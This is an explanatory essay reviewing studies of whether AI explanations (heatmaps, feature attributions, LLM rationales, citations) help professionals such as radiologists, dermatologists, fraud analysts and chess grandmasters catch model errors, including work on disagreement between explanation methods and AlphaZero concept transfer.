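None of the real explanations significantly changed the revenue lost compared with the risk score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts, by about 16 and 14 seconds per purchase respectively.

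The analysts noticed when the features in an explanation were random or irrelevant. They rated the available information much lower and felt less confident than with real explanations. But they did not pass more cases to a senior colleague, and their results stayed similar. These comparisons are imperfect because the analysts saw SHAP first and the random and irrelevant features last, when they may have already learned to ignore explanations.

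In 2021, Jesus and colleagues tested the same three analysts with the same explanation methods and reported that explanations improved accuracy. Half of the purchases in that study were fraudulent, compared with 15% of those the analysts normally review. The analysts could not pass a case on, and every mistake counted equally, whatever it cost the merchant. At the real fraud rate, approving every purchase would be about 85% accurate, better than the analysts managed in any condition, but it would let through every fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all of this at once and used larger samples, so their experiment can't be used to tell which change made the difference.

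### Doctors with language models

Language models can give doctors much fuller reasons than a heatmap or six features. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4's explanations with 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with a chain of thought. The chain-of-thought group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

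Spitzer and colleagues report one of the best results for explanations with practising specialists. They conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct errors, but their figures on wrong advice do not support this. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with a chain of thought and 30.6% with the plain output. With the ranked list, they accepted the wrong first choice 80% of the time.

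Part of the gain may come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it wrote a chain of thought and in 75% with the plain output. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the chain of thought. But a second analysis, limited to cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, found no significant difference. Radiologists who saw a chain of thought may simply have accepted more correct diagnoses.

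In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied explanations in the form of cited sources. 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, saw a language model's answer with its citations, judged whether each citation supported the answer, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

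| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician wrong, model right: physician switched to the right answer** | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| **Physician right, model wrong: physician kept the right answer** | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Relying on the citations was reasonable on average, because the model was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found a supportive citation, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But physicians who relied on citations could be misled when one seemed to support a wrong answer. The researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so some physicians may have judged a citation supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions. Every physician saw citations, so the experiment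 cannot show how much of the overall gain came from the citations.

### When an explanation helps people catch mistakes

Explanations more reliably change how often people accept advice than how well people tell right advice from wrong. Accepting advice more often can still improve decisions when the advice is usually right, but explanations are a poor safeguard because they fail when the expert most needs a warning. The clearest example with professionals is the biased heatmaps, which did not make clinicians suspicious of a model even though they showed it relying on bones.

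More persuasive explanations may lead people to accept wrong answers more often. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), such explanations increased acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as right ones, and accuracy did not improve. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people became worse at detecting wrong answers as explanations became more convincing. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) found that participants who trusted the AI less performed better, but the AI was right only half the time, so distrust helped more than it would with most real systems.

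In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), however, explanations helped lay participants tell right advice from wrong. The AI's advice was right 60% of the time, and each condition had 20 people. On logic questions from a law school admission test, people who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5% of the time, while those who also saw a language model's explanation were right 72.5% of the time. The second group accepted more of the right answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of the wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%), but still missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

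The explanations had no such benefit on visual puzzles. Participants corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when they saw a written explanation and 37.5% when they saw the AI's probability for each option, but the differences between conditions were not significant (*p* = 0.055). In a separate test with 27 people, adding an explanation to the AI's answer raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

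The difference may arise because people can check a verbal argument against the question more easily than a description of a visual pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* similarly argues that explanations are unlikely to reduce over-reliance when people could easily do the task themselves, or when checking the explanation is as hard as the task. The benefit of combining text with heatmaps fits this account, since the text names a finding and the heatmap shows where to look for it.

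Access to the underlying evidence may also help. In a fact-checking study that Sun describes, Warren and colleagues (2026) gave participants the source documents. Explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanations, and participants often used the documents to identify persuasive but misleading explanations. But the dermatology physicians also had the sources, and they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases in which they saw support for a wrong one.

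## Who knows enough to judge an explanation

The explanation "the model predicted pneumonia because of the cloudy patch in the lower right lung" contains two claims. One is medical, that the patch exists and is a sign of pneumonia, and the other is that the patch caused the model's prediction. A radiologist can check the medical claim on the X-ray but cannot see what the model used. A machine learning researcher can test the claim about the model by covering the patch and running the model again, but may not be able to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung.

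Few people can check both a model's prediction and its explanation. *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Heinrichs, Kies and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 498 physicians in Germany, most of them radiologists, in 2021 and early 2022. Of these, 43% called themselves quite or very familiar with AI, although 67% had never used it at work. The sample probably overstates familiarity, since 95% said they were interested in AI, and knowing how to test a heatmap takes much more than familiarity with AI.

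### Practising a field and talking about it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), distinguish two kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, while people with interactional expertise cannot, but have spent enough time with those who can to discuss it competently. Collins, who had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades, later tested this idea by answering the same technical questions as a physicist from the field. Nine specialists read both sets of answers. Seven could not tell who was the physicist, and the other two picked Collins.

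A radiologist can judge an explanation of a network without being able to train one. A radiologist with interactional expertise in machine learning would know to ask whether anyone had covered the hospital's marker and run the model again, and would understand the answer. A team can also divide the work, as when engineers generated altered images of moles and dermatologists described what had changed.

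In the same experiment, specialists who saw only text could not tell someone who did the work from someone who only talked about it well, which is a reason to be careful with written rationales. Language models learn largely from text, and a model's rationale can read like a radiologist's even if the model never received the X-ray.

### How an outsider chooses between experts

Patients have neither kind of expertise, and doctors are often in a similar position outside their own specialty. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the opinions of other experts, assessments of their competence (including qualifications), signs of bias, and their track records.

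Arguments are difficult for a novice to use because the premises are technical. A novice may notice that one expert has an answer to every objection, but that could be a sign of skill in debate. The number of experts on each side can mislead too. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, the thousandth follower adds no evidence. A second expert's agreement is useful only if

P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is true) > P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is false)

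Goldman is more hopeful about track records. A novice who cannot follow an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse can still check whether it happens when predicted. A model's accuracy on test data is a similar record, but only for its predictions. An astronomer could also predict eclipses correctly with Ptolemy's system, which wrongly puts the Earth at the center. For explanations to have a track record, someone has to derive checkable consequences from them, for example that covering the marker will change the output.

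### Lay people and physicians with the same kinds of explanation

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how people with different amounts of medical knowledge respond to explanations. In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right about ten. Depending on the group, the AI's prediction came with a confidence figure only, a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same label, or an explanation written by GPT-4V. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same people's accuracy without AI.

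| | Prediction only | Heatmap | Similar images | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| **AI wrong** | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
| **All images** | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. They did better overall because the AI was usually right. If people had responded the same way to an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time, written explanations would have done worse than the prediction alone.

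One of the misleading explanations concerned a harmless but irregular mole that the AI had labelled melanoma. The explanation, generated by GPT-4V, was that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, but a lay person had no way of knowing that this kind of harmless mole is often asymmetric too.

In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of a wide range of skin diseases and typed in their diagnoses. This was much harder, and without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. AI raised that by 21.5 percentage points on average. The bare prediction added 25.8 points and the written explanation 17.7, but the difference was not significant. Wrong predictions hardly affected accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' expertise.

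Accuracy is a poor test of that protection because the physicians' accuracy started so low. If they were also right about 11.5% of the time on the images the AI got wrong, bad advice could lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 percentage points, whereas the public started at about 70%. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis would also have been misled with no change in score.

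The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which is a fairer comparison. Students were more often "deferential" than physicians, meaning that they were right only on images that the AI also got right. But that label also fits someone who ignored the AI and did not know enough to diagnose the other images. The share of physicians who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's written explanation before making their own diagnosis. Each combination of format and order had about 19 physicians, so the difference is roughly four people.

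One clearer benefit of written explanations was that physicians' confidence followed their accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 when they worked without AI.

#### Physicians outside their specialty

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared 106 radiologists with 117 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have little formal training in it. Everyone received a suggested diagnosis for each X-ray, and half of the X-rays also had arrows pointing to the area that determined the diagnosis. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists and 3.4 among the radiologists.

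Only the first increase was statistically significant, but this does not show that the two groups responded differently. The radiologists were already so accurate that they had little room to improve, and the arrows seemed to help them considerably on the hardest case.

More importantly, all the advice was right, and the researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate if the physician agreed with the advice. The arrows may have helped people see the disease, or just made them more willing to agree. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, physicians often failed to reject wrong advice, and the group thinks these participants would have failed too. The arrows also came from a senior radiologist, so they were probably more precise than most heatmaps.

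Knowing the subject well probably helps a person catch a bad explanation, since the physicians who answered more questions correctly also found more flaws in GPT-4V's rationales. Neither experiment shows how much knowledge a person needs.

### What a background in AI changes

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared how people with and without a background in AI judge explanations. In the study, 96 students on a university AI course and 83 people with no knowledge of AI or programming watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch supplies. The robots moved identically and differed only in the "thoughts" they displayed. One gave reasons in ordinary language, one announced each move ("I will move right"), and one showed unlabelled numbers. Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and how understandable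 they were.

The robot that gave reasons did best overall in both groups. The AI students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, yet ranked the robot that displayed numbers as more intelligent than the one that made announcements. Many assumed they could use the numbers to find faults if the robot failed, even when they could not say what the numbers meant. People without an AI background showed no clear preference on intelligence, and some thought the robot must be intelligent because they could not understand its numbers.

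The numbers were Q-values, which estimate the future reward from each available action. The robot picks the action with the highest Q-value. Q-values show which action the robot picks but not why, and without labels nobody could tell which number belonged to which action. Ehsan and colleagues therefore call the faith in numbers unwarranted.

The students who trusted the numbers had some reason to, because the Q-values were the only one of the three displays that came directly from the calculation behind the robot's choices. But they overestimated what they could learn from them. Both groups liked the reasons in ordinary language best, and these came from a separate system that produces what a person might plausibly have said while making the same moves. The study measured only impressions and did not ask anyone to diagnose a fault, so it cannot show whether the students' training would have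 helped them do so.

### Explanation methods that contradict each other

Even professionals who use explanation methods every day often have no good way to choose between them. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists expected the methods to agree on which features mattered most, their order of importance, and the direction of each feature's effect, but not on the scores, because different methods use different scales.

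The researchers turned these expectations into measures, the simplest of which is

feature agreement = number of features in both top-*k* lists / *k*

Suppose one method's top three features for a loan decision are income, debt and age, in that order, and another's are debt, income and savings. Feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement, which counts only features in the same position on both lists, is 0.

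They compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. On a dataset about criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes gave negatively correlated rankings, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Feature agreement looked better, but any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three, and random lists would score 0.71 on average. On news articles, where each word is a feature, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), while two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

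In a separate study, the researchers showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with explanation methods and asked which explanation they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

#### Different questions and different models

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) replies that many of these methods compute different quantities, so they need not agree. For the credit model that subtracts points for income above £30,000, SHAP's score of +20 for income and a gradient of −1 point per £1,000 are both correct, because SHAP compares the applicant with the baseline and the gradient describes the effect of a small raise. Someone who picks SHAP out of habit gets a correct comparison with the baseline, but the applicant may have wanted to know how a raise would change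 the score.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between explanation methods to differences in how they split credit among interacting features and how they treat correlated features. It divides the data into regions where these differences matter less, and the methods agree better within each region.

Explanations can disagree even when they all come from the same method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models on 24 datasets and found that models of different types, such as decision trees and linear models, could make equivalent predictions and still get different feature scores. Both sets of scores may be faithful, as they would be if one X-ray model used the cloudy patch and another used the marker. In that case, a domain expert's opinion is useful for choosing the model but is not a reason to doubt the explanation method.

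### One standard or several

Specialists also disagree with each other. When three dermatologists rated the AI explanations in the skin disease study, their kappas were 0.42 for correctness and 0.37 for how informative the explanations were. Experts on models differ in their working methods. In *DECODE* (2026), experts judged automatic descriptions of the features inside a language model. One read clusters of similar descriptions before looking at any examples, while another said the clusters had little influence on any decision.

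When experts disagree, researchers usually combine their ratings into a single verdict. Xu and colleagues averaged the three dermatologists' ratings and called an explanation high-quality if both averages were at least 3 out of 5. Ratings of 3, 3 and 3 pass, and so do ratings of 5, 3 and 1, even though the dermatologist who gave the 1 thought the explanation was about as bad as possible.

Developers can also force explanation methods to agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that the methods give more similar scores, to an adjustable degree. This could be useful if it produces a simpler model, for which methods that measure different things give similar results. But agreement is then much weaker evidence that an explanation is right because, by Goldman's condition, a second method adds little if training would have made it agree with the first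 whether or not the first was right. Agreement without such training is more informative. *XALIGN* (2026) treats it as a sign that an explanation is not a quirk of one method, but notes that it does not prove the model's rule correct or causal.

Whether to seek consensus among experts depends on what they disagree about. If two dermatologists disagree about whether a mole is malignant, a biopsy can settle the question better than averaging their opinions. If one wants an explanation to begin with the signs of danger and the other wants a complete description, neither is mistaken, and a benchmark that averages their ratings judges explanations by a standard that neither holds. Separate scores represent their views more accurately, but make it easier for a developer to publish only the highest one. Choosing the main standard before testing would prevent that.

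### Learning from a stronger chess player

So far the judges have known at least as much about the subject as the model has learned. In chess, however, programs have been stronger than any person for many years. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could accurately read many human chess concepts from its network.

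Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers chose positions in which two late versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. For each position they compared the line of play that the search preferred with worse lines, and looked for a direction in the network's internal values that separated them. In its simplest form, they chose the non-zero vector *v* with the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours vectors with few non-zero entries, such that

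*v*·*z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ stands for the network's internal values at step *t* of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ for those at the same step of a worse line. The vector *v* represents a candidate concept that the preferred line has more of at every step. Other positions serve as examples of the concept if their preferred lines pass the same test.

Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them in two ways:

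- To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the finished program on the concept's examples. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The requirement for a suitable student eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
- To test whether a concept was new, they tried to rebuild *v* from patterns in the network's internal values, using either human games or AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error, which removed another 27.1%.

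Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied three or four concepts each. They first solved about four puzzles per concept. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, without any verbal explanation or name for the concept. Finally they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
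|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| **2** | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| **3** | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| **4** | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **All** | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but calculating it from the number of concepts that improved, stayed the same or got worse gives at least 0.32. The gain is still statistically significant with the larger figure, but less strongly.

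#### What the grandmasters learned

The experiment with people had no control, unlike the experiment with the early version of AlphaZero, which used the copy trained on random positions. The grandmasters may have learned only that the right moves in these puzzles look strange. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they think top players are less susceptible to it because they look for unusual ideas all the time. They call the study a proof of concept. A second group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have shown how much of the gain came from the concepts.

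The test was a kind of forward simulation, because the correct answer was AlphaZero's move. It suggests that the examples contained something the grandmasters could use to predict the program. It does not confirm any verbal description of the concept, including the researchers' own, which they warned may be incomplete.

Learning to match a model also would not show that its reasons are good in general. Suppose radiologists studied films sorted by the classifier that relies on Northside's metal marker. They could learn to look for the marker and then match the classifier perfectly on new films without learning anything about pneumonia. AlphaZero's moves are a better standard than this classifier's outputs because AlphaZero is known to win games. A similar experiment in medicine would have to score the doctors against confirmed diagnoses, preferably at a hospital with different practices.

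### When rejecting an unfamiliar reason is a mistake

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, to g5, where a black pawn could attack it by advancing to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The detour, which looks like a waste of time, draws the pawn forward and weakens the black king's defences. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on its original square.

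A grandmaster would have been wrong to dismiss the detour on the principle that good players do not waste moves. The principle summarises the positions people have seen, and this one is an exception. One participant described another of AlphaZero's ideas as "not natural", which is a fair way to say it was unfamiliar but not a reason to reject the move.

The clinicians who saw heatmaps highlighting low bone density could have objected because they knew how that feature relates to the disease, which is a much better reason than never having seen it used.

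Chess players can settle a disagreement like this by playing out the moves with the pawn on each square. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof that nobody understands. Recorded winds provided a similar check on the Aurora weather model, whose success in the tropics many meteorologists might otherwise have taken for an error. A doctor who reads that a model relied on an unknown feature of a mole has no such quick check. Someone first has to confirm that the model uses the feature, and then find out whether the feature predicts melanoma in patients from other clinics. Until then, the doctor can decline to act on the explanation without calling it false.

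When a model predicts better than people do, that is a reason to investigate its unfamiliar rules, but not to adopt them. AlphaZero is good at choosing moves, which is also what the grandmasters wanted to learn. The system that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk was good at predicting who would die under the care patients were already getting, but the doctors needed to know who could safely go without that care.
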